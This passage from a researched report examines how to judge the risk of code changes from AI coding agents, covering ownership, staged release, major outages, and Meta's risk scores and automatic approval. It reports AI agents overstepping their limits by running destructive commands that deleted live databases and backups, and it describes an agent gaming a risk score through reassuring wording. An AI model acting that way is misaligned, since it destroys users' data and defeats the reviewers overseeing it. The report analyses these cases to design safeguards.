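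*CODEOWNERS-Aware Escalation for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, suggests flagging owners who haven't reviewed their paths in the past 60 to 90 days. It proposes adding three points to a change's risk score for each file without an owner and two for each file with an inactive one. These point values are one engineer's guess, but checking for inactive owners takes little effort and is hard to object to.

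An owner's demand for extra approval is the most direct sign of a change's consequence. If the accounts team wants two people to approve any change to password resets, it evidently thinks a mistake there would be serious. The shop can compare such rules with its loss levels, and if a strict rule protects a level 1 service, someone should ask why. If the purchasing team had added itself as an owner of the dashboard's sales totals, asking why would have uncovered the script that orders refrigerators.

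None of the three checks would flag the `money` library. Three teams use it and none owns it, but it matches the `*` line, so it is listed as belonging to all 20 developers. A change that edits only `money` crosses no boundary between owners, and nobody has asked for extra approval. Any developer can approve the change, so someone from the dashboard team might check only the sales totals and miss a mistake in the tax.

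To fix this, the shop's program should treat a file that matches only the `*` line as having no owner. It should then look up which services use the modified function and ask their owners instead. For the function that rounds tax, it would ask the owners of checkout and payments, and the payments owners should have to approve because the loss level of payments is 4. For the function that shortens large numbers, asking the dashboard team is enough.

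The longer-term remedy is to give the library an owner. Greiler and colleagues recommend this for code with unclear accountability, and add that the owner needn't make every change as long as she knows about them. But they advise against forcing strong ownership everywhere. In Office, many engineers deliberately work on the same files, and an expert in the area approves their changes. The engineers they interviewed worried much more about files that had ended up with many authors by accident.

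### Fifty files and three lines

GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review*, a plan for a new feature, criticizes `CODEOWNERS` rules for matching file paths and ignoring what a change does. Under such rules, a safe refactor of 50 files gets the same review requirements as a three-line change to a critical part of authentication. If the 50 files belong to eight teams, the refactor may even need eight approvals while the authentication change needs only one.

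The objection holds within a single folder, because no path rule can distinguish a corrected comment in the login code from an edit that lets people in without a password. It is weaker between folders, because the shop can require a second approval for login code and nothing extra for newsletter templates.

The comparison also assumes that the refactor is safe, which nobody knows until someone checks. Some of the language-model refactorings described earlier broke more than 20 callers. A change to 50 files may be unlikely to go wrong but still do a lot of damage if it does.

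GitLab plans to keep path patterns as one of several signals in its risk levels, which seems sensible. Checking a path is easy and always gives the same result, and an agent can't change that result by writing a reassuring description.

### When agents write most of a component

Measured ownership rests on the assumption, which Greiler and colleagues stated in 2015, that an engineer has to know a file to change it, but an agent can change a file even if no one in the company knows the file.

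Suppose an agent makes 90 of the next 100 changes to payments, and five developers make two each. If the shop counts the agent as an author, payments has a dominant contributor with 90% of the changes and looks strongly owned. If the shop credits each change to the developer who requested it, payments could have one dominant owner or many minor ones, depending on who made the requests. Either way, the ownership figure no longer shows whether anyone understands payments.

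*Agentic process evidence* (2026) argues that approval and later audits depend on an author who remains available to answer questions, and that an agent is no longer available once its session ends.

The person who gave the agent its instructions may not be able to answer either. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students whose agents had written their code. The median student had read 30% of the code before committing it. 58% of the students disagreed that they could explain any part of it to a colleague, and 55% couldn't modify it without the agent. Professional developers presumably read more, since they may have to repair the code at night.

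People seem willing to answer for code that no longer feels like theirs. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026) reports a study of 30 participants. Their sense of possession fell as the AI contributed more, but their willingness to be accountable for production systems stayed fairly stable. That is reassuring about declared ownership, though a willing owner who hasn't read the code is still a poor reviewer of it.

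*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) offers some evidence on who repairs agents' work. It followed 6,774 merged changes by agents in popular open-source projects. In the same repositories and period, the odds that a fix followed within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (plausible range 1.10 to 2.39). The same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes, and people opened 27.4%. "The same agent" means the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, so the fix may have come from a new session with no memory of the original work. The changes date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer agents may do better.

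Over a longer period, people may take on more of the work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Sawada and others of 508 agent-generated files, in which people made 83.2% of all commits. Nobody seems to have repeated the Windows study on software written mostly by agents, so it is unknown whether the number of minor contributors still predicts failures in such software.

The shop could instead look for evidence that a person has recently had to understand the code. Pilone and colleagues note that the maintainers of large open-source projects may mostly review changes rather than write them, which a count of authors misses. Approving a change wouldn't be enough evidence, because He and colleagues found many reviews without comments at the company they studied. The shop could count a developer as a current owner of payments if she has written a detailed review comment or tracked down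 a fault there in the past 90 days. If nobody qualifies, it should treat payments as code without an owner and give someone time to learn it before approving the agent's next change.

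## How staged release limits harm, and the outages that escaped it

When the storefront fails, the amount of money the shop loses depends on exposure, meaning what share of customers the fault affects and for how long. The shop can limit both by releasing changes gradually.

### How staged release works

In a *staged release*, a company gives a change to a small share of users or machines first and extends it to more only if nothing breaks. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, releases its software this way several times a day. According to *Code Orange* (2025), a new version first handles the traffic of Cloudflare employees, then goes to growing percentages of customers, starting with those who don't pay. Before a release, the team that owns the software has to write down how fast the release will widen, which measurements indicate success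 or failure, and what happens if a step fails.

Those measurements are *health checks*. For the storefront, they might be the share of pages that return an error and the number of orders per minute. If they get worse after a stage begins, *automatic rollback* restores the previous version without waiting for a person. Teams at Cloudflare set their own limits. Some wait longer between stages, and others stop at a very low error rate, even though this blocks some harmless releases.

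A *feature flag* is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off while the program is running. The shop can install new checkout code everywhere with its flag off, then turn it on for 1% of customers. If orders start to fail, someone turns it off within seconds. But a change to a flag can also be wrong. Google Cloud (2025) traces a disruption of almost nine hours on 19 May 2025 to a configuration change that disabled a flag by mistake.

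None of these techniques makes a change more likely to be correct. They reduce its exposure, and therefore its consequence.

### A formula for the loss

The shop can estimate the cost of a faulty change like this:

loss = hourly loss × share exposed × hours until detection and rollback + lasting harm

The hourly loss is what the fault costs per hour when everyone is exposed to it. With the storefront down, the shop misses up to €300,000 in sales an hour. If a fifth of that would have been profit, it loses up to €60,000 an hour. *Lasting harm* is whatever remains after the shop undoes the change.

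- A fault that is live for everyone for two hours costs 60,000 × 1 × 2 = €120,000.
- A fault caught at 1% of traffic after ten minutes costs 60,000 × 0.01 × 1/6 = €100.

If nobody notices the fault at the first stage, the shop adds up the losses from each stage. Half an hour at 1% followed by a quarter of an hour at 10% costs 60,000 × (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25) = €1,800.

Ten minutes is optimistic for anything but a complete failure. At 6,000 orders an hour, 1% of traffic for ten minutes is only ten orders. If the fault stops every order, ten missing orders stand out. If it stops one order in 50, there is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that all ten go through and the shop releases the change to more customers. The shop would need about 150 orders, or two and a half hours at 1%, for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. One failed order in 150 might not look unusual.

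A fault that stops one order in 50 costs about €30 over those two and a half hours at 1%. The shop can therefore keep the early stages long for most changes. The main drawback is that useful changes reach customers later.

### Harm that rollback leaves behind

Suppose an agent's change to accounts contains a command that deletes the table of customer addresses. The shop sends 1% of traffic to the new version, but the old and new versions use the same database. The first time the command runs, the table disappears for everyone. Rolling back restores the old program, which has no addresses to read. The shop has to restore the table from a backup and loses any addresses customers entered after the backup.

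Staging helps more with wrong payments. In ten minutes at 1% of traffic, the hundredfold overcharge would cost ten customers about €50,000 in total, instead of costing 1,000 customers almost €5 million, though someone would still have to correct the harm to those ten. With leaked data, a small first stage limits the leak if each visitor sees one stranger's address, but not if the fault opens a page that lists every customer, because a single visitor can copy the whole list.

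*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a case in which stopping the fault was much easier than repairing the damage. Cloudflare had written a cleanup task to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. The task requested the blocks awaiting deletion from a server, but it left a value in the request empty, so the server returned every block and the task began to delete them all. Because it deleted them gradually, an engineer was able to stop it after 50 minutes, when it had removed about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks. Restoring the last of them took another four hours, because some had also lost their settings on Cloudflare's machines.

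Staged release is also poor at catching slow and silent faults. Health checks usually compare figures over minutes or hours, so a program that gradually fills its memory and crashes on the fourth day will pass. So will a rounding mistake that makes every invoice wrong by a cent, because every page still loads and every order goes through. If a silent fault costs the shop €100 an hour and lasts six months, it costs about €438,000 in total, more than three times the cost of the two-hour outage. The formula can give the correct cost of such a fault only once someone knows how long it lasted.

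The shop can therefore lower its estimate for a change at level 3 or below because of staged release, if the fault would show up quickly, but not for a change at level 4, where rollback can't undo the loss. It also has to be sure that the change will go through the stages. In three of the best-known outages of recent years, the company had staged release for its software, but the fault reached everyone through something else.

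### A data file that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a crash takes down the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of sensor update. New code went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Data files with new rules for spotting attacks were not released in stages.

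In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new type of rule. Rules of this type had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because the tests and the first few rules all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. Four rules of this type worked without trouble in March and April.

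On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in field 21. An automatic validator passed that rule because the validator was also written for 21 values. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The update affected 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024).

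For software on other people's computers, the duration in the formula has to run until the machines work again. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but using that figure would give far too small a loss. The withdrawal protected machines that hadn't received the file yet but did nothing for those that had already crashed, which people at first had to repair by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) puts the share of sensors back online at just over 97% on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the update. The last 1% is within the normal weekly variation.

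### Staged code and unstaged data

Every request to Google's cloud services passes through Service Control, a program that checks that the customer is authorised and within quota. Ventrata, a company that depends on those services, republished Google's full report on the outage of 12 June 2025 in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). According to the report, Google had added new quota checks to Service Control two weeks before the outage and released them region by region. But the new code ran only when the program processed a certain kind of policy, and none existed yet, so the release reached every region without the faulty code ever running.

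On 12 June, a new policy with some blank fields went into the database that holds the quotas. Google copies that database around the world within seconds, because quotas apply globally. Service Control read the blank fields in every region, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the new checks within 40 minutes. Most regions then recovered, but one of the largest took up to 2 hours 40 minutes because so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database. Google's customers also had outages. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records 2 hours 56 minutes of disruption, and some of Ventrata's checkout orders and payments failed.

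Google believes that a feature flag would have exposed the fault during staging, because the company normally turns on new features for internal projects first. That is plausible, but someone would also have had to try a policy of the new kind, with blank fields, while the flag was on for only a few projects.

### A gradual change with a global effect

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a change that engineers were rolling out gradually. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to classify each visitor to a site as a person or a program, based on traits listed in a file. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new copy to its entire network.

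According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers began changing database permissions at 11:05 UTC so that users could see details of more tables. The query that generated a file of traits did not specify a database, so it now returned many columns twice. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that handled traffic had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software stopped with an error instead of ignoring the file.

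The engineers were updating the database one part at a time, but any updated part could produce a bad file, and every file went to the whole network. The network failed, recovered when a good file arrived five minutes later, and then failed again. This pattern made the fault harder to diagnose, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Errors began at 11:28, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

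Some customers still on an older version of the traffic software saw no errors, but every visitor to their sites got a bot score of zero. Sites that blocked suspected bots could therefore also turn away real people. A health check that counted only errors would have missed this.

### What the signals would have shown

Before each outage, a reviewer might have judged the change by its size, file path, place in a dependency graph or ownership records. The last four rows of the table are inferences from the companies' descriptions of their systems.

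| | CrowdStrike | Google Cloud | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Two detection rules in a data file | A quota policy in a database | Permissions on a database |
| How it travelled | Straight to customers' Windows machines | To all regions within seconds | In a file rebuilt every five minutes and sent to the whole network |
| Was staging bypassed? | Yes, though sensor code had stages | Yes for the policy; the code had gone through the stages without running | Yes for the file; the permissions changed gradually |
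| Diff size | Small, so low concern | Small, so low concern | Probably small, so low concern |
| File path | A data file, so probably low concern | A database entry has no path | A possible security risk, with no hint of lost traffic |
| Dependency graph | Nothing from code alone; very high if it includes data files | Nothing from code alone; very high if it includes database tables | Nothing from code alone; very high if it links the database to the file |
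| Ownership | No warning, since detection engineers write such rules routinely | No clear warning | Points to the database's owners, who may not have known about the query |

Diff size would have been misleading, because all three changes were probably small. For Cloudflare, though, the size of the output file would have been an excellent signal, because it had always been the same until it more than doubled. A program that compared each new file with the previous one could have blocked the larger file, even if nobody understood how the permissions affected its size.

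A dependency graph built from code would have missed all three links, just as it would miss that the shop's tax report reads the accounts table. A graph that also recorded which programs read each file and table would have shown that a program in the Windows kernel read the detection rules, and that a program every request passes through read the quota policies. Cloudflare's link is harder to record, because someone would have had to know that the query depended on permissions as well as on the data.

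Even a complete graph would have given every earlier, harmless update the same high rating. Cloudflare built 288 of these files a day. Reading each for half an hour would take 144 hours of staff time a day, and a person might well have missed the duplicates. The graph is more useful for deciding which files need an automatic check or a slower release.

The best question to ask beforehand was whether anything the change affects would reach everyone at once. The answer was yes in all three cases, but none of the four signals covers this. The shop can work it out in advance by listing every route that code, settings and data take to its live systems, and how long each takes to reach all customers. If it releases new code in stages but sends out new settings immediately, an edit to the settings file that specifies whether the bank expects payments in cents or euros shouldn't get any credit for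 staged release.

File paths and dependency graphs would have been more useful earlier, when engineers first proposed the faulty code. CrowdStrike's code had been on customers' machines for almost five months before its outage, and Google's had been in place for two weeks. Both pieces of code would have rated high on either signal, since CrowdStrike's ran in the kernel and Google's ran in a program that checks every request. A careful reviewer might then have noticed that neither handled a missing value. The shop therefore has a reason to review code that reads settings and data at least as closely as the settings and data themselves.

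### Slowing the fast routes

All three companies decided to slow releases through the channels that had spread the faults. CrowdStrike now releases its rules to successively larger groups of machines, waiting after each step, and lets customers choose when to receive them. Google promised to spread such data gradually, even when there is a business reason to send it everywhere at once.

By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases configuration in stages and rolls it back automatically. Its software also keeps using the old file if it can't read the new one. Cloudflare itself expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it, and this follows fairly directly from the design.

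The fast routes let a security company send out new rules quickly when attackers change their methods, so slowing those routes delays protection. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. It began while engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. Cloudflare has since concluded that releasing a change almost instantly is often useful but rarely necessary. The shop could keep one fast route for emergencies and require a second person to approve its use.

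### An agent that deleted a database without proposing a change

All of this assumes there is a change to examine, but an agent with access to live systems can also run commands, which take effect without a merge.

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers courses in data engineering. In early 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another of his websites to Amazon's cloud. He wanted the two sites to share infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude advised against this, but Grigorev didn't think separate setups were worth the trouble and expense. He managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy a whole setup of servers, networks and databases with one command.

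Fortune (2026) traces the loss of Grigorev's live site to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the live system from material that was safe to delete. An agent that was supposed to clear up duplicates ran Terraform's destroy command and erased the site, including a database with two and a half years of course records and the snapshots meant for recovering it. Grigorev got the database back, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and his hosting now costs 10% more. He was not a novice; Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* reports that he teaches Terraform in his own courses.

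No reviewer could have caught this by reading changes, because the command had no diff or file path and no owner had to approve it. Almost all of the loss in the formula was lasting harm, which staged release would not have reduced.

It does help to restrict what an agent can delete and to make deletion slow. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to the hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent had tried to fix a problem with a password or key in a test environment by deleting a storage volume, according to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026).

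The provider eventually recovered the data. It also widened its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out a deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Such a delay lets the shop undo the deletion of a database if somebody notices within two days. The shop could also deny its agents any login that can delete live data and keep its backups in a separate account.

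These limits don't cover bad advice to people. In Amazon's 2026 retail outages, an AI tool gave an engineer guidance from an outdated wiki, according to the company's account in Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*.

### Why famous outages give no error rate

Checking whether a change reaches everyone at once would have flagged the changes behind all three outages. But looking only at outages leaves out the harmless changes, so it can't show how often the check gives false alarms. Cloudflare's file alone went out about 105,000 times a year, and the check would have flagged it every time.

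We also can't tell from these cases how many outages the question would miss. All three outages came from data or settings, which makes code signals such as diff size look weak. A different selection might include a 5,000-line rewrite of a checkout page that stopped sales for a day, and diff size would look much better.

Staged release probably works better than these cases suggest, because a company that catches a fault at 1% of traffic has little reason to publish a report about it. Hindsight also makes the dependency graph look more useful than it is, because a missing link is easy to draw once an outage has revealed it.

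To measure how good a signal is, the shop would have to rate its changes before release and keep every rating, including those for the thousands of changes that were followed by no incident. At 200 changes per working day, it would have about 50,000 rated changes after a year, but it might have only a handful of serious incidents to compare them with.

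## Scores learned from past incidents, and automatic approval at Meta

The shop has only a handful of serious incidents a year, too few to learn which changes cause them. Meta has traced thousands of incidents to particular changes, enough to train a statistical model. The model gives each new change a *risk score*, an estimate of the chance that the change will cause an incident. Meta first used these scores to hold back risky changes during busy periods. It now also uses them to help decide which changes can go live without a human reviewer.

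### How to train a risk score

Training starts by linking past incidents to the changes that caused them. Academic researchers usually have to guess the cause, by taking a bug fix and assuming that earlier changes to the same files introduced the bug. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) write in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* that such guesses can be extremely inaccurate. At Meta, engineers investigate every severe incident and record what triggered it. The trigger may be one change, several changes, or something else, such as a hardware fault or a surge in traffic.

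The next step is to describe each change by its *features*, meaning facts that a program can look up when the change goes live. Meta's engineers considered almost 100 features and kept about 15, including how many files the change edits, how often its author has changed those files, and whether an earlier change to one of them caused an incident.

Someone then fits a model, which means finding the weight for each feature that best matches what happened to past changes. Meta began with *logistic regression*, which adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. A version for the shop, with three features and invented weights, might look like this:

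z = −7 + 2 × (past incident) + 1 × (critical service) + 0.5 × ln(lines changed)

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The first two features are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The one-line edit to the currency units is in payments, a critical service, and the edited file has never caused an incident. The edit's z is −7 + 0 + 1 + 0 = −6, which gives a score of 0.25%. If the file changed in the 2,000-line rewrite of the recommendations strip has caused an incident before, the rewrite's z is −7 + 2 + 0 + 3.8 = −1.2, and its score is 23%.

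The last step is to set a threshold. Meta runs its model over three to six months of past changes and finds the score that a chosen share of them, such as 5%, exceed. It can then flag any new change that scores higher. A lower threshold catches more harmful changes but delays more harmless ones.

### What Meta's score caught

Meta calls its model the Diff Risk Score. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version. The researchers drew the training data from 855,282 changes in one part of the company, with 1,981 severe incidents among them, and tested the model on 181,052 later changes with 305 severe incidents. Because harmful changes are rare, a model could be right more than 99% of the time by labeling every change safe. The researchers therefore trained on a sample with five harmless changes for each harmful one, but kept the real proportions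 in the test data.

| Riskiest share flagged | Changes flagged | Severe incidents caught by logistic regression | Severe incidents caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,053 | 18.7% (57) | 26.2% (80) |
| 10% | 18,105 | 27.9% (85) | 42.3% (129) |
| 50% | 90,526 | 84.6% (258) | 88.5% (270) |

"Caught" only means that the model flagged the change. A person who then read it might still have approved it.

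Flagging 5% of changes at random would catch about 5% of the incidents, so the regression did almost four times as well as chance. Even so, only about one flagged change in 159 caused a severe incident. The scores were more useful for finding safe changes. The half of changes that the regression rated safer caused 47 severe incidents, or about one per 1,900 changes.

The best language model was small by current standards, with 13 billion parameters. Meta had trained it on the company's past changes and then *tuned* it on changes labelled harmful or harmless. Its input was the title, the edited code and the author's plan for testing the change, and its output was 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The score was the probability the model assigned to 1. Without tuning, the same model identified only 12.1% of severe incidents at the 5% level, and a model with 34 billion parameters identified 10.8%,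 both worse than the regression.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* mentions catching 60% of harmful changes by flagging 10% of all changes, but as an example of how the score works, not as a test result.

Meta first used the score to relax its *code freezes*, periods such as holidays when engineers are not allowed to release changes. In the winter freeze of 2023, the company flagged only 16% of changes, and engineers released about a third of those anyway after giving a reason. Mockus and colleagues report that 42% more changes went live than in the previous winter's freeze, while severe incidents fell by 52%, a drop of about two-thirds per change. There was no comparison group, so other differences between the two winters may explain part of the drop. Meta (2025) adds that during one event in 2024 it released over 10,000 changes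 that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact".

### A smaller test at Prime Video

Most companies have far fewer incidents to learn from. Amazon's Prime Video also freezes changes, which it does during live sport. It wanted a model that needed no information about authors or the history of the code. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) began with 377 reports of incidents attributed to a change. They kept only the cases where they were confident of the cause, which left 149 risky commits to compare with 2,831 safe ones.

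Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 measured features of each commit, such as how deeply its code was nested, and standard code checkers counted style violations. The researchers trained several models on these features, including XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They also asked language models to judge the commits directly. They gave the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the code, its description, the measured features, some business background and six labelled examples.

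| | Precision | Recall | Risky commits caught, of 149 | False alarms, of 2,831 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 92.6% | 78.8% | About 117 | About 9 |
| Random Forest, another model built from decision trees | 81.1% | 83.0% | About 124 | About 29 |
| Logistic regression | 11.6% | 19.9% | About 30 | About 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with examples | 15.7% | 77.9% | About 116 | About 620 |

Sonnet 4.5 caught almost as many risky commits as XGBoost, but engineers would have had to read about 740 commits instead of 127 to find them.

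Code structure was a much better predictor than change size. XGBoost reached an F1 of 0.809 with structural features alone and 0.565 with size features alone, and removing size from the full model made almost no difference. This is consistent with the outages that began with small changes. But in Meta's regression, which was trained on far more incidents, the number of changed lines was one of the three strongest predictors. The XGBoost result comes from 149 commits at one company, which isn't enough reason for the shop to discard size.

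XGBoost's results probably look better than they would in practice. The sample is small, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 72% to 85% given sampling error alone. The testing method is a bigger concern. Kurup and colleagues divided the commits into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. They did not separate the parts by date, so the model could be trained on later commits and tested on earlier ones. *KG-Commit* (2026), another paper on predicting defects, warns that this can produce optimistic results. The 149 risky commits also came from only 100 code reviews. If one review supplied several similar commits, some may have been in the training data and others in the test data. Kurup and colleagues leave testing in date order and a trial during live events for future work.

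Precision also depends on how common incidents are. About 5% of Prime Video's commits led to an incident report. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about two changes in a thousand cause an outage at Meta. If XGBoost had the same recall and false-alarm rate on 100,000 changes, 200 of them harmful, it would catch about 158 of the 200 and raise about 330 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 93% to about a third. Sonnet 4.5 would raise about 22,000 false alarms on the same changes.

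Language models have improved a great deal since Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025. Moving from Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 raised F1 from 0.216 to 0.261. A 2026 model that could search the whole codebase and run tests might do far better, but nobody seems to have published an evaluation of one. For now, the evidence supports using a language model to measure features, or tuning one on past incidents, rather than just asking it whether a change is risky.

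### What reviewers do with a score

A reviewer can't tell from a score of 23% where to look. Liu and colleagues tried to fix this by highlighting the parts of a change that received the most attention in Meta's language model. They tested this on changes that had caused outages, in which experts had marked the responsible lines. The two most strongly highlighted blocks of code included a responsible line in 53.85% of cases, and checking both blocks meant reading about a quarter of the changed lines. Almost all the success rates in the study are whole multiples of 1/26, so the test may have included as few as 26 changes.

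Of the 55 engineers who left feedback, 48 were negative, though annoyed engineers may have been more likely to respond. Some complained that the tool highlighted test files or routine code. It could also highlight code that had lowered the risk score, because attention shows only that a passage influenced the score, not in which direction.

*Learning from Change* (2026), a study of incident prediction in financial IT, prefers models based on decision trees partly because regulators expect firms to be able to explain their risk assessments.

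The evidence about giving high-scoring changes an extra reviewer is better. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues ran a randomised trial at Meta on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% (*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*). Half went through normal review. For the other half, Meta's software added a suitable reviewer and showed the author a warning if they tried to release the change without approval. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason.

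Reviewers wrote 6% more comments on the second group, and authors abandoned 13% more of the changes. The share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold was 9.56% higher, while the time from proposal to release was only 0.45% longer. Because the extra reviewer was assigned at random, it and the warning very probably caused these differences.

However, the trial did not measure whether fewer incidents followed, and a lower score is weak evidence that a change has become safer. The model's input includes the title and test plan, which the author writes, so an agent that had learned which wording lowers the score could lower it without improving its code.

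### How Meta approves changes without a human reviewer

Over one year, the average change that people at Meta released grew by 105.9% in lines of code, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both averages cover the same changes, each developer produced about three times as much code as the year before. Meta attributes over 80% of the increase in the number of changes to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

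Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which it described in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (May 2026). RADAR runs a series of checks on each change and sends any change that fails a check to a human reviewer.

It first checks the source of the change. Some changes come from a fixed script that makes the same edit in thousands of files. Once people have approved the script, its changes skip the remaining AI checks. Others come from an AI agent that follows a *runbook*, a prepared set of instructions for one type of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reversed them. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, so that a bad one can't change too much code. Human authors must have suitable experience and belong to a team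 that responds to incidents.

RADAR then excludes certain code regardless of its score, including open-source code, code that already requires additional reviews, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting. It also checks changes made by people for forbidden phrases and file types.

The next check uses the Diff Risk Score. The condition depends on the source, and each part of Meta can adjust it:

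| Source of the change | Usual score condition | Does a language model review each change? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved fixed script | None | No |
| AI agent or AI-generated bulk edit | Among the safest 20% | Yes |
| AI runbook with a strong record | Among the safest 50% | Yes |
| Person | Among the safest 5% | Yes |

One part of Meta has relaxed the condition for automated changes so much that the score hardly matters, and it relies on the language model instead.

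The language model reads the code and sorts each edit into categories. Deleting unused code, adding tests and correcting comments count as safe. A suspected bug, a security weakness or a large structural change counts as risky, and one risky finding sends the whole change to a person. To approve a change, the model must also report confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

RADAR waits for a set period before approved changes from agents and scripts go live, and a person can still reject them during that time. When a change written by a person passes, its author can release it at once and have a colleague read it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter conditions, nobody has to read it.

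### What RADAR's results show

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them, peaking at about 25,000 reviews a day. Engineers reverted the changes it released at one third the rate of other changes, and those it released caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Automatic approval is clearly possible at this scale, but it is harder to say whether it is as safe as human review.

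The one-fiftieth figure compares very different kinds of change. RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents regardless of who reviews them. This effect could be large. In the 2024 test, the half of changes that the tuned language model rated safer caused 11.5% of the severe incidents, about one eighth as many as the riskier half, before Meta had changed how it reviewed either half. RADAR adds several more filters, which could plausibly account for the rest of the difference.

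Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and the paper acknowledges that its figures don't show cause and effect. A fair test would take changes that had passed every check, release a random half automatically and send the rest to human reviewers. Meta's trial of extra reviewers shows that it can run such experiments. Having people read a random sample of the automatically approved changes would also help.

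The figure is also harder to interpret because Meta calculates the rate from all the changes that RADAR reviewed, although RADAR released only 62% of them. If every incident came from a released change, the rate for those changes would still be very low, at about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes.

In RADAR's favour, experts at Meta examined the incidents from its changes and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. They were judging their own company's system with hindsight, but their conclusion fits the evidence that many human reviews are approvals without comment.

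The evidence about thresholds is weaker. Meta at one point made the safest 50% of changes eligible for RADAR, up from the safest 25%, and the paper reports that safety did not get worse. But it gives a single incident rate for the whole period, not separate rates for before and after Meta raised the threshold.

The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time from proposing a change to closing it by "over 330%", which cannot be literally true because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The figure may mean that changes with human review took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction 77%. If they took 3.3 times as long, the reduction would be 70%. Either would be a large gain, although easy changes would probably have closed faster than average even without RADAR.

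### Why a score mostly measures likelihood

Meta's training data records only whether each past change caused a severe incident. An incident that cost €1,000 would count as much as one that cost €5 million, if both were classed as severe. The model therefore learns how likely a change is to cause a severe incident, but much less about how bad the incident would be.

This matters most when a company uses the score to skip review. Suppose the shop automatically approved every change with a score below 1%. The recommendations rewrite, at 23%, would go to a reviewer, while the far more dangerous currency edit, at 0.25%, would go live without review. The formula would have worked correctly in both cases, because the currency edit is unlikely to be wrong.

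RADAR's design suggests that Meta knows this. It always excludes financial-reporting code from automatic approval, however low its score. The shop would need a similar exclusion for payments. Copying Meta's might not be enough, because code that charges customers isn't necessarily financial-reporting code.

Comparisons between models and human experts have the same bias. Before Meta had risk scores, it asked experts to list the parts of the codebase to protect during a freeze. Mockus and colleagues calculated that those lists would have flagged 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of severe incidents. Their best model would have caught 60.8% by flagging the same number of changes. The model is clearly better if all incidents matter equally, but Meta had asked the experts for the code they considered most important as well as most likely to fail. Some may have listed code that rarely breaks but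 would cause terrible harm if it did, and counting incidents gives them no credit for including it.

The worst events may also be missing from the training data. The shop makes about 50,000 changes a year. At Meta's rate of two in a thousand, 100 of them would cause an incident. If one incident in 200 were a level 4 loss, the shop would have one such loss every two years on average, and a single year's training data would probably include none. Collecting more data of the same kind would help only slowly.

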